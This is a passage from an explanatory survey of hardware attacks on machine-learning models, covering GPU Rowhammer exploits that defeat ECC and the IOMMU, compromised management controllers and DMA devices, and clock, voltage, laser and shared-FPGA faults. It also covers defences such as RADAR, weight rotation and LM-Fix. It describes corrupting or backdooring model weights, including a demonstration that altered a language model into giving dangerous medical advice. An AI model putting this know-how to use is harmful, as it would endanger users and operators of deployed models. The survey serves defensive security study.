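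ECC stopped the attack because all eight flips were isolated. NVIDIA responded with a security notice saying that "enabling System-Level ECC mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). The advice covered workstation and data-centre products from seven lines, Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Lin and colleagues found that ECC on the A6000 uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. This overhead helps explain why some operators leave ECC off.

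### From one flip to the whole machine

Three more attacks appeared in April 2026: GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. They target page tables instead of weights, which lets the attacker do far more with a single bit flip.

Each program has a page table that translates the addresses it uses into physical memory locations, which keeps one customer's program out of another's data. NVIDIA cards store these tables in their own memory chips, alongside the models. The attacker first gets one of its own page tables placed over a weak cell. Flipping the bit in that cell changes a physical location in the table, so that one of the attacker's addresses now leads to another of its page tables. The attacker can then write to that address to edit the translations and point them anywhere in the card's memory.

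The hard part is again getting the target, here the page tables, placed where the attacker can hammer it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the driver at first keeps page tables in a region far from user data, where an attacker cannot hammer them, and puts new ones among user data only after that region fills up. It also found an efficient way to fill the region and a way to detect, from a brief delay, when the driver creates the next page table. *GDDRHammer* found a different weakness, in NVIDIA's standard allocator. It also measured Rowhammer on 25 cards with GDDR6 and got about 64 times as many bit flips on average as earlier work had, according to *GPU Memory Exploits*, by the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams. *GeForge* corrupts the page directory, one level above the page tables that *GDDRHammer* attacks. It produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer gaming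 card, and 202 on a workstation card, according to Schneier on Security.

This removes the main limit on earlier attacks on models, which could change only the bits that lay on weak cells. After a single lucky flip elsewhere in memory, an attacker who controls the page tables can write any value to any weight with ordinary instructions. Lin and colleagues changed one branch instruction in the card's memory, in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices. Image classifiers that used it fell from accuracies of up to 80% to 0%. The weights were unchanged, so checking them would have found nothing wrong. Lin and colleagues could also read a language model's weights out of the card.

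The attacker can then reach the host's memory too, because a page-table entry also records whether an address lies in the card's memory or the host's. Changing that field lets the card read and write host memory over their usual data link. The IOMMU, which limits the parts of host memory a device can reach, can stop this, so GDDRHammer and GeForge take over the host only if the IOMMU is off. If it is on, they still give the attacker control of everything in graphics memory, including any models there.

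GPUBreach compromises the host even with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA's driver keeps some of its own data in memory that the IOMMU allows the card to write to, and uses that data without sufficient checks. Lin and colleagues corrupted this data from the card, which caused the driver to write out of bounds. Because the driver runs with full privileges on the host, this gave the attacker complete control of the machine.

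All of this assumed that ECC was off, as it is on some rented cards.

### GPUThor: enough flips to defeat error correction

The same University of Toronto group removed that assumption in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026). Earlier attacks on graphics cards had activated each harmful row about as often as each decoy, so most activations went to decoys. Attacks on ordinary computers had long hammered the harmful rows more often, but this did not work on graphics cards because they merge repeated requests for the same row. The group found requests that the card does not merge and discovered that the memory's tracker steps in far less often than earlier researchers had assumed. These findings let them activate a harmful row up to 110,000 times between refreshes, nearly nine times the lowest number known to cause a flip.

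They hammered four banks on each of four workstation cards for a day per bank, with ECC off, and repeated the test with the 2025 method for comparison. The last two columns count flips that fell within the same 16 bytes, the block size they infer for NVIDIA's unpublished ECC.

| Card | Flips, GPUHammer method | Flips, GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
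| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |

For comparison, GDDRHammer had managed 758 flips per gigabyte on an A6000, and the best-known attack on DDR4 main memory reached about 550,000.

Chance explains most of the double flips. If flips land at random, the number of pairs that share a block grows with the square of the number of flips. A bank on the A5000 has about 4.2 million blocks and had 23,597 flips on average, so chance would produce about 66 pairs. The researchers counted about 77 per bank. With GPUHammer's two flips per bank on the A6000, the chance that both shared a block was about one in eight million. ECC was therefore a sound defense against GPUHammer, but only because flips were rare.

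Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three cards did not offer the option. Hammering four banks of the A6000 with ECC on produced 94 uncorrectable errors, about one an hour, and one silent corruption. In the silent case, three bits had flipped, and the card changed a fourth and logged a correction, as in the example above. An earlier version of the results, reported by The Hacker News, had 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from a single bank.

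Causing an uncorrectable error is a crude but successful attack, because it stops every program on the card and leaves the card unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker who kept causing these errors could keep a cloud machine with an A6000 out of service for about 5.5 hours a day, assuming each recovery takes about 18 minutes.

The errors can also give an attacker control. After the card detects a double flip, programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can still use the corrupted data. Of the 94 errors, 26 fell in a part of a page-table entry where an attacker could use them. With the IOMMU off, the researchers gained full privileges on the host in less than a millisecond and kept them after the crash. With the IOMMU on, 10 milliseconds was too short for the longer GPUBreach route, so they used the silent corruption, which does not trigger a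 shutdown. The finding that an attacker can get past ECC and the IOMMU together is therefore based on one triple flip in one card.

The GPUThor paper shows the attack gaining full control with ECC on only for the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported this for all four cards. With ECC off, the attack took over the host on all four in 36 to 72 seconds, including the search for a usable bit flip. The same exploit with GPUHammer's method needed almost 22 hours on the A6000.

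The GPUThor tests crashed the card or took over the machine, but none involved a neural network. Damaging a model would not take much more, because Lin and colleagues used the same control of the page tables in GPUBreach to ruin image classifiers. Attacking weights directly should also be easier, at least with ECC off. If flips fall evenly across the 16 bits of a weight, and half of them go from 0 to 1, one flip in 32 can set the top exponent bit. Even on the A4000, the least affected card, that would leave more than 2,000 suitable cells in every gigabyte.

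### Which systems are exposed?

All of these attacks on graphics cards require the attacker to run their own program on the card. Another customer sharing the card can do this, as can anyone who persuades a workstation's owner to run untrusted code, but someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model cannot. The workstation attack does not require customers to share a card, because the attacker's aim is to go from an ordinary user account to control of the machine.

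A customer's exposure to the attack depends partly on how the provider shares its cards. If customers take turns on one card, their data can end up in the same bank. NVIDIA's hardware partitioning gives each customer separate memory channels, and its confidential-computing mode gives a customer the whole card. Lin and colleagues concluded in *GPUHammer* that both arrangements prevent one customer from flipping another's bits with their method, although they did not test either.

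The type of memory matters even more. The table combines the published tests of the GPUHammer, GeForge and GPUThor teams.

| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards tested without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX 3060, A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, workstation cards of the later Ada generation |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the stacked DRAM in data-centre accelerators, where the largest language models run. No published attack has flipped bits in HBM on a working graphics card. GDDRHammer and GeForge both state that their attacks do not currently work on the A100 or the newer H100, which use HBM, and suggest that error correction inside the memory chips is probably hiding single flips.

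These negative results are only weak evidence that the cards are safe. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations, not many more than GDDR6 needs. DDR5 main memory also has error correction inside its chips, and attackers have bypassed it. Results also depend on the attack method. On the A6000, a better method raised the count from 22 flips to more than 57,000. The GPUThor team searched just one gigabyte on each of the cards where it found no flips. The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 contain processors from the same families as the vulnerable workstation cards, so the processor alone does not determine whether a card is vulnerable. Differences between the memory chips, or in how they track frequently activated rows, are a more likely explanation. None of these tests covered GDDR7, the memory in newer consumer cards such as the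 RTX 5090.

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web. The GPUThor researchers advise operators not to share cards between customers, to restrict untrusted programs and to watch the card's count of corrected errors, which rises during an attack. ECC is still worth turning on. Without it, the researchers took over a machine with an A6000 in about a minute. With it, they needed four days to find suitable bit flips without setting off the card's alarm, then just under two minutes to carry out the attack.

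## What other hardware routes can corrupt a model?

A Rowhammer attacker can change only the memory cells that happen to flip. Several other server components can write to memory as part of their normal operation, and an attacker who takes over one of them can set a weight to any value. Other attacks don't change the stored weights but make the chip calculate incorrectly or load the wrong data.

### Server components that can write to memory

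A server's management processor, also called a baseboard management controller (BMC), has its own firmware and network connection, so technicians can restart the server or reinstall its software remotely.

A BMC can corrupt a model by changing software that runs before the model loads. When a server powers on, its processor runs firmware from a flash chip on the motherboard. The firmware starts the operating system, which loads the graphics driver and then the model. Secure Boot makes the firmware reject any software without a valid digital signature. An attacker who can write to the flash chip can turn off this check and start a modified operating system that can change the model's weights.

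NVIDIA's security team carried out the first part of this attack. It found 18 flaws in one BMC's firmware and built nine working exploits. It also found an interface that let the BMC read and write the host's flash chip, and used it to disable Secure Boot. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* argues that a backdoor in the BMC of NVIDIA's DGX servers could control every program on the machine, including language models. This is a vendor's claim, but it follows from what a BMC can do.

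Attackers can reach many of these controllers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that in August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others. Its scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, but that figure doesn't show how many had the flaws or how many were in servers that run AI models. Some flaws let an attacker bypass the login. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) reports this for OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware.

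Attackers have probably used at least one flaw of this kind. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a login bypass in a widely used BMC firmware to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It is reportedly the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Cyber Security News. The listing is evidence of attacks on servers, but not on models.

Malicious BMC firmware that one customer installs on a rented server can also survive a reinstallation of the operating system and the server's handover to the next customer. Eclypsium showed this in 2019 with an attack it named Cloudborne.

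A device can also reach memory while the server is running. Network cards, storage drives and graphics cards read and write the host's memory directly, because their large data transfers would be slower if the processor had to copy every byte. This is called direct memory access (DMA). An attacker who controls such a device can use DMA to overwrite a program or a model.

In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov demonstrated such an attack from NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network processor that runs its own operating system. Operators install these processors partly for security, because they take over networking and encryption from the host. Lyakhov bypassed Secure Boot on the processor, installed malicious code that loads before its operating system, and showed how to launch a DMA attack on the host from there.

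Weights usually pass through the host's memory on their way to a graphics card, so a DMA attack could alter them during loading. Once the weights are in the card's memory, the attacker also needs access to the card, such as through control of its driver.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026 Eclypsium, in partnership with NVIDIA, demonstrated how an attacker with this kind of control could change a language model's answers. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA platform, which raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In another test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

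International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) does not name the component that the researchers compromised, the access they started with or the method they used to change the weights. The passage it quotes from Eclypsium's report refers in general terms to "a sufficiently privileged component". Such a component can change the weights or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) after the usual checks have finished. Geller adds that the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Lyakhov's attack on the network processor is one conceivable way in, but nothing in these accounts connects it to the demonstration.

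The two examples therefore show how much damage an attacker with privileged access can do, but give little idea of how hard that access is to get. It is also unclear whether the minute includes the time needed to get it.

The speed is plausible for the last step, copying an altered model into memory. An attacker who can write freely to memory does not need to search for sensitive bits. They can use ordinary methods to train an altered version of a published model in advance, then copy it over the original. A current link between a host and a graphics card carries about 64 gigabytes a second, so replacing all 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion weights would take just over two seconds. Changing a small part of the model would take less time.

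This also explains how the altered model could give fluent, specific wrong answers, which are hard to produce with a few bit flips. As Geller describes, Eclypsium warns in its report of a similar problem in programming. A small change could make a model more likely to weaken the check that a website is genuine, or to choose an unsafe software component. A user could easily mistake either for one of the model's ordinary errors.

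何 reports that an NVIDIA spokesperson responded that the industry already knew of these hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block them. This is consistent with NVIDIA's role in the work, since a company can help demonstrate an attack on a system whose protections are incomplete. But the protections work only if they are on and the attacker doesn't control the software that manages them. The IOMMU is often off by default, and the operating system sets its rules. GPUBreach took over a host even with the IOMMU on.

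Both companies have a commercial stake in the findings. Eclypsium sells monitoring that checks AI servers' firmware against a database of more than 30 million known-good files, and NVIDIA benefits from reassuring customers. Eclypsium joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups in December 2025. Two independent hardware security experts reportedly endorsed the findings.

### Making the processor calculate wrongly

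A processor works in steps set by a clock signal. At each tick, small storage circuits called registers capture the results of the previous step. The clock must leave enough time for those results to arrive:

time for the calculation + time for the register to settle ≤ time between ticks

Suppose a chip has 5 nanoseconds between clock ticks and a multiplication needs 4.2. If an attacker inserts an extra tick after 3 nanoseconds, the register stores an unfinished result. Lowering the supply voltage has the same effect because transistors switch more slowly, and the multiplication may then need 5.5 nanoseconds. These errors can be large because the highest bits of a sum, which depend on carries from all the lower ones, often arrive last.

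Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Imperceptible Misclassification Attack on Deep Learning Accelerator by Glitch Injection*, disturbed the clock of an accelerator built on a Xilinx programmable chip. They targeted the convolution layers, which pick out visual patterns, and corrupted the sums those layers pass on. Without any knowledge of the models, they made eight of the nine ImageNet classifiers they tested misclassify more than 98% of images by disturbing 10% of the clock cycles used for computation. When they knew the model and the input, they could make ResNet50 misclassify every test image by disturbing at most 1.7% of the cycles.

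These networks were much larger than the digit-recognition networks in most early hardware attacks, which partly addresses Xu, Arafin and Qu's doubt about whether such results carry over. The attack also leaves no trace in memory, because the stored weights stay correct.

An attacker can sometimes lower the voltage without touching the chip, because graphics cards let privileged software adjust their voltage and clock speed to save power. In *Lightning*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2021) used these controls to attack four networks on three commercially available graphics cards. Faults at arbitrary moments had little effect, but faults with a chosen timing and location reduced accuracy by 64.5% on average and by 78.3% at most. In 67.9% of targeted attempts, the network gave the wrong answer the researchers wanted. The attacker here controls the cloud host, but the customer's isolated virtual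 machine is supposed to keep them out.

A laser can disturb a much smaller part of a chip. Light of the right wavelength frees electric charge in silicon, which can briefly switch a transistor. In *DeepLaser* (2018), Breier, Hou and colleagues fired short pulses of near-infrared light at an ATmega328P, a simple 8-bit microcontroller used on many hobbyists' Arduino boards. They first had to open the chip's package so the light could reach the silicon.

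They targeted the activation function, which a neuron applies to its total. A well-timed pulse made the processor skip an instruction. In ReLU, this could force the output to zero. The sigmoid function, which squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1, is

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the processor skips the instruction that changes x to −x, it computes 1 / (1 + e^x) rather than the sigmoid σ(x). The result equals 1 − σ(x), so a neuron that should output 0.95 outputs 0.05. Breier and colleagues concluded that such faults in a network's hidden layers (those between its input and output) can change its answer.

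One wrong neuron in a large layer often won't change the prediction, so an attacker may need many precisely timed pulses during a single prediction. That is feasible on a microcontroller that processes neurons one after another, but harder on an accelerator that computes thousands at once. A laser spot about a thousandth of a millimetre wide also covers many more transistors on a modern chip than on an ATmega328P. The published success rates for clock and voltage faults may not apply to the edge accelerators of 2025 and 2026, because each chip design has its own timing margins and power regulation.

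### Attacks between customers on a programmable chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer can rewire by loading a file. If a cloud provider divided one FPGA between two customers, their circuits would be separate but would share a power supply. In *Deep-Dup* (2021), Rakin, Luo and colleagues showed that one customer could use the shared supply to corrupt the other's neural network.

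An FPGA has little on-chip memory, so the victim's accelerator keeps its weights in separate DRAM and fetches them in small packages as it needs them. The attacker fills part of the chip with circuits that switch rapidly and draw as much current as possible. Briefly turning them on lowers the voltage throughout the chip. If this happens while a package is arriving, the victim's circuits can miss the new data and store the previous package again. A sequence of packages A, B, C, D then becomes A, B, B, D.

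The attacker can choose which package the victim replaces with a copy of the previous one, but not the new weights themselves. To choose packages, Rakin and colleagues used differential evolution, a search method that starts with a random set of candidates, combines them into new ones, and keeps those that do the most damage. The attacker can measure the damage from the victim's answers alone, so the search can work without the weights or gradients that progressive bit search requires. The attacker's circuits also detect the small voltage changes caused by the victim's activity, which they use to time each attack.

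The researchers built a shared FPGA and attacked six network designs, including ResNet-50, MobileNet and the object detector YOLOv2. The attacks succeeded on all six, in both image classification and object detection.

*Deep-Dup* is limited mainly by its need for two customers to share a chip at the same time. Amazon's F1 service, for example, gave each customer whole FPGAs. It also rejected designs with circuits that feed their output straight back into their input, the simplest way to waste power.

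### How the routes compare

The most precise routes require the attacker to control a privileged component, and faults in the computation usually disappear as soon as the attacker stops causing them.

| Route | Access needed | What the attacker can change | How long it lasts | Specific defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMC or boot firmware | A flaw in the BMC, or control of the host | Any weight, through the operating system | Can survive reinstallation | Verified boot, separate management network |
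| DMA from a device | Control of a device such as a network processor | Any memory the device can reach | Until the model reloads | IOMMU |
| Laser | An opened chip and laboratory equipment | A single instruction | One calculation | Light sensors, repeated calculation |
| Clock disturbance | Control of the chip's clock signal | Results in chosen clock cycles | One calculation | Clock monitor |
| Lowered voltage | Contact with the chip, or privileged software | Results during the drop | One calculation | Voltage monitor, locked settings |
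| *Deep-Dup* | Part of the same FPGA | Which package of weights repeats | Until the package reloads | One customer per chip, voltage monitor |

Verified boot extends the idea behind Secure Boot to every stage of starting a machine. A small piece of code that nobody can change checks the firmware, the firmware checks the next program, and so on. This stops modified firmware from running if the check itself works. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) defeated verified boot with a brief voltage drop on NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's Autopilot. The drop reactivated a hidden boot program that NVIDIA had disabled in finished products, which gave them full control of the chip. Even when verified boot works, it checks each program only at startup, so it would miss a later change to the weights in memory.

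The IOMMU works during normal operation and uses a separate table of permitted memory for each device. An operator can turn it on without new equipment, but the rules must be narrow, because a network processor that is allowed to write to all of the host's memory is as dangerous as one with no IOMMU. An attacker who already controls the operating system can rewrite the rules.

Voltage and clock monitors detect the disturbance itself rather than the damage it causes. A common design sends a test signal down a chain of simple circuits at each clock tick and records how far it gets before the next tick. The signal covers less of the chain if a voltage drop slows it down or if the next tick comes early. In either case the chip can discard the result and repeat the calculation. The designer has to set the threshold carefully, because a busy accelerator causes voltage drops of its own. A monitor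 in one corner of a large chip may also miss a drop in another.

Manufacturers can counter attacks made through software by locking the settings. Murdoch and colleagues' *Plundervolt* (2020) used Intel's voltage controls to cause errors inside a protected part of the processor, and Intel then released an update that disabled those controls. Locked settings do not stop an attacker with wires attached to the chip, or *Deep-Dup*, which lowers the voltage by drawing current.

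An accelerator can also check its results by calculating them twice and comparing the answers. This roughly doubles the computation and misses errors that affect both calculations in the same way, as *Deep-Dup* would if both used the same duplicated weights. A run-time check of the weights in DRAM would also miss the attack, because those weights are still correct. A checksum that depends on each package's position would detect it if the accelerator verified the checksum after the package arrived.

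## Can a corrupted model be detected or repaired?

The simplest way to check a model's integrity is to hash its file when the model loads. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which the operator compares with a trusted copy of the fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, so this check catches a model that someone altered on disk or during download. Like verified boot, it misses later changes in memory, such as Rowhammer bit flips, because they leave the file intact. To deal with those flips, the operator must either check the model while it runs or make it less sensitive to them.

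### Repeating the hash and testing the answers

An operator can check for corruption by hashing the weights again once they are in memory. In *BridgeHammer* (2026), which describes a backdoor attack on computers whose processor and graphics unit share memory, this took 2.4 milliseconds for a small classifier with 262 kilobytes of weights and 206 milliseconds for ResNet-50, with 24.3 megabytes. At that rate, a 140-gigabyte language model would take about 19 minutes. Faster hardware would help, but a full check has to read every weight, which is already much of the work of producing a token. The researchers ran their check only once, at deployment, so it would miss later bit flips.

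*FATCAT* (2026) suggests rehashing at intervals, during idle time, or only for the layers that matter most for safety. One check at start-up is not enough, because in the paper's own attack, a single pulse while a robot was starting could make it behave dangerously until someone shut it down.

Checking a model only at intervals gives an attacker time to act between checks. Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) argue in *LM-Fix* that long intervals can still be safe because Rowhammer is slow, and they cite GPUHammer as evidence. The much faster GPUThor attack has since weakened that argument.

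Testing a model on inputs with known answers will reveal whether it has collapsed, but not whether it fails only on a few inputs the attacker chose. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that changes how ResNet-18 classifies one particular image with fewer than eight bit flips on average, while other images keep their usual labels. If a change affects one input in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because the test images will not contain the attacker's trigger.

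### How RADAR checks weights as it uses them

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, made run-time checks cheaper by concentrating on the bits that attackers prefer. They ran progressive bit search 100 times on each of two image classifiers with 8-bit weights, making ten flips each time. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 were in a weight's top bit, as were 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18. RADAR works as follows:

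1. Before deployment, divide each layer's weights into groups of, for example, 512.
2. Add up the weights in each group. Divide the sum by 256 and by 128, round both results down, and write 0 for an even result and 1 for an odd one. These two bits are the group's checksum.
3. Store the checksums in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer on DRAM cannot reach them.
4. Recompute each group's checksum when its weights arrive from DRAM during a prediction.
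5. If the new checksum differs from the stored one, set every weight in the group to zero and carry on.

Flipping a top bit changes the sum by 128, which always changes the second bit of the checksum. Two such flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which changes the first bit. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, as in the last row of this example with a group of four weights.

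| Change | Weights | Sum | Checksum | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −20, 33, 10 | 28 | 00 | – |
| One top bit | −123, −20, 33, 10 | −100 | 11 | Yes |
| Two, same direction | −123, −20, −95, 10 | −228 | 10 | Yes |
| Two, opposite directions | −123, 108, 33, 10 | 28 | 00 | No |

Li and colleagues use two secrets to make such pairs hard to arrange. A random key determines whether the sum adds or subtracts each weight, so the attacker cannot tell which pairs will cancel. Each group also contains weights from widely spaced positions in the layer, so the attacker does not know which weights share a group.

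Setting a group to zero works fairly well because most weights are already close to zero, while a harmful bit flip usually turns a small weight into a large one. Zeroing also discards the group's correct weights, so smaller groups preserve more accuracy but need more storage for checksums. Ten chosen flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.8% to 0.18%. RADAR detected about 9.6 of the ten on average, and zeroing the affected groups brought accuracy back to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights and 60.7% with groups of 512. The larger groups needed 5.6 kilobytes of checksums, and the checks added 1.8% to the running time on a simulated Arm processor. CRC, a standard error-detecting code, added about five times as much time and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

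Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the checksums but not the secrets, and who added ten more flips intended to cancel the first ten. Detection fell sharply when groups consisted of neighbouring weights but hardly changed when each group's weights were spread out. The attacker could also avoid the top bit, but then needed about 30 flips to do the damage of ten, and a third checksum bit would detect those.

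*Rotated Robustness* gave the attacker the secrets as well. Two bit flips were then enough to ruin each of three language models, one to do the damage and one to restore the checksum. It also found that RADAR works badly when random errors are widespread. With errors in three of every 10,000 weight bits, each of four language models failed in all 1,000 trials, compared with at most 3.4% of trials without any defence. So many groups of weights contained an error that zeroing those groups did far more harm than the errors themselves.

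### Limiting the damage

Clipping limits the values inside the network. If a neuron's output never exceeds 6 in normal use, the software can replace any larger value with 6, so a weight that has jumped to 32,768 can no longer send a huge value to the next layer. Clipping does not help against bit flips that keep values within the normal range, such as the single flips that Guo and colleagues used to break language models. Clipping the weights themselves has the same weakness. *BitHydra* limited each layer's weights to their original range, and its attack still made Qwen1.5 and Llama-3 keep generating text up to the length limit in at least 98% of cases.

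Storing weights at low precision limits the damage each bit flip can do. The extreme case is a binary network, where each weight is either −1 or +1 and a flip can only change its sign. Abumandour and colleagues cite results in which using binary weights in ResNet-20 raised the average number of flips that progressive bit search needed from 28 to 541. But the developer must retrain the model from scratch, and in the *Aegis* experiments binary weights reduced accuracy by 1 to 11 percentage points. Binary weights can also make targeted attacks easier. With 50 flips, one backdoor attack succeeded on 90% of images with a binary VGG16, compared with 71% with the ordinary version.

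Redundancy means storing or calculating something more than once. Storing three copies of every sign bit would let the hardware take a majority vote, but it would add two bits per weight, or 25% more memory for an 8-bit model. Galil and colleagues therefore tried protecting only the most sensitive weights. Protecting the most sensitive 1% stopped progressive bit search on every model they tested. However, their own sign-bit attack fully or largely bypassed the existing defences they tried it on.

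*Aegis* makes it harder for an attacker to know which part of the network will produce the answer. It adds small classifiers, called exits, to the hidden layers so that the network can classify an image early. For each image, it picks a few exits at random and uses the first one that is confident enough, or the last one it picked if none is. An attacker who corrupts only the final layer therefore won't affect images classified at an earlier exit. *Aegis* also trains the exits on the outputs of a deliberately corrupted copy of the network.

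Wang and colleagues tested *Aegis* on two image classifiers and four image collections, allowing the attacker 50 bit flips. Three targeted attacks succeeded between 52% and 100% of the time without a defence and between 0.3% and 36% with *Aegis*. When they redesigned the attacks to target all the exits at once, success rates rose to between 10% and 61%, so the defence made attacks harder but did not stop them. *Aegis* lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and roughly halved the average prediction time, because many images left at an early exit. The extra classifiers increased the size of the small ResNet-32 from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes.

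*An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a small retest by students at the University of Toronto, raises doubts about both parts of the design. On easy images of handwritten digits, predictions clustered at certain exits, which would help an attacker choose where to aim. The students also replaced the special training with ordinary data augmentation, which means training on rotated, blurred or partly erased images. In all four comparisons, a backdoor attack succeeded less often with augmentation than with the special training.

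Other defences try to keep attackers from flipping the bits they choose. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) inserts random dummy operations so that carefully aimed flips become random ones, which usually do little harm. This approach leaves a gap for CoarseHammer, which does not need careful aim. Abumandour and colleagues point out that several other defences protect only the weights, not the small high-precision parts that CoarseHammer targets. Hashing those parts frequently should take little computation.

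### Protecting language models at serving speed

A check that adds little delay to an image classifier can slow a language model considerably. *Rotated Robustness* rebuilt RADAR in software for an NVIDIA H200, a data-centre graphics card, and ran it on Qwen2.5-7B. Reading the prompt took only 4.4% longer, because the card uses each weight for thousands of prompt tokens at once. Generating text took 123% longer, or about 80 milliseconds per step instead of 36, because the card had to check all the weights again for each new token. The paper proposes a rival defence, and it notes that RADAR's original test used a very different processor.

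Their own method does not look for flips but makes them less harmful. In the failures they traced, the flipped weight multiplied an unusually large intermediate value. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W, and for any rotation matrix Q with transpose Qᵀ,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The operator can therefore store the rotated weights QᵀW and rotate the inputs as they arrive, and the result stays the same apart from rounding. The rotation spreads each large input over many positions. An input of 64 spread evenly over 4,096 positions has a size of 1 in each (64/√4096), so a corrupted weight multiplies 1 instead of 64.

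Progressive bit search ruined eight undefended language models with 2 to 18 bit flips each. With the rotation, two small models failed at the 79th and 99th flips, and the other six survived all 100. QuaRot, an existing rotation method designed only to improve quantisation, protected the five largest models about as well, so operators who already use it may have some protection. Neither method protects the scales, embeddings or normalisation values, which attackers can also target.

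LM-Fix, by Tahmasivand and colleagues, tests the whole model instead of its individual weights. After each user's prompt, it runs a fixed input of about 200 tokens through the model and treats any difference between the final layer's output and a stored reference as a sign of a fault. In 500,000 trials on each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights, it detected between 91% and 99.8% of random single-bit flips. The flips it missed were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on the model's predictions. To repair a fault, LM-Fix finds the layer whose output has changed, narrows the fault down to particular rows and columns of weights, and solves a set of linear equations for the original values.

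LM-Fix also detected every flip attack in a test on one model, but those attacks were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the fixed input could look for flips that don't change its result. In a mixture-of-experts model, the input might never reach some of the experts, so flips in those experts would go unnoticed.

*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) can correct bit flips without using extra memory. It computes error-correcting bits for the top bits of the most sensitive layers and stores them in the lowest bits of layers that tolerate small changes. A secret key scatters neighbouring weights among different blocks of the code, so concentrated flips do not overload one block. Ten flips cut the MMLU score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 71% to 27%, and the correction restored every original bit. In a test without the secret scattering, on a model with half a billion weights,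 an attacker who knew the code's layout needed about 600 errors to do the damage that 26 flips did to the unprotected model.

The experiments assume that errors never hit the layers that carry the hidden bits. How much of the model is protected also matters. When Rahaman and colleagues protected a tenth of ResNet-18, they corrected every flip in that part, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because other flips had ruined the rest of the model.

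Dedicated circuits can check weights on their way to the processor, so the weights don't have to be read a second time. *SILK* (2026) describes one such design, which also checks intermediate results.

| Method | Added time | Added memory | What happens to a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR in software, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4% for the prompt, 123% per new token | 0.05% | Zeroes the group |
| Rotation, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1% for the prompt, 4.8% per new token | 0.1% | Weakens its effect |
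| LM-Fix, ten models | 1% to 7.7% with replies of up to 200 tokens | Under 1 KB to detect, 1.9% to 5% to repair | Restores the weight |
| *SANAI*, with a checking circuit | No delay on a small test chip | None | Restores top bits in protected layers |
| *SILK*, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.41% for reading the weights | Check bits inside the data | Detects it |

Checks on weights don't cover the KV cache, where serving software keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. The software may reuse these results for other users whose prompts begin the same way. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each stored block and checking the hash before every reuse. If the hash doesn't match, the software discards the block and recomputes it.

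### Silent errors in large fleets

Chips also make errors without an attack. Google, Meta and Alibaba have all seen silent data corruption from faulty hardware at scale, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), and it caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta was training Llama 3. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such errors could affect training every one to two weeks. ECC protects stored data, so it does not prevent the errors a faulty circuit makes in arithmetic.

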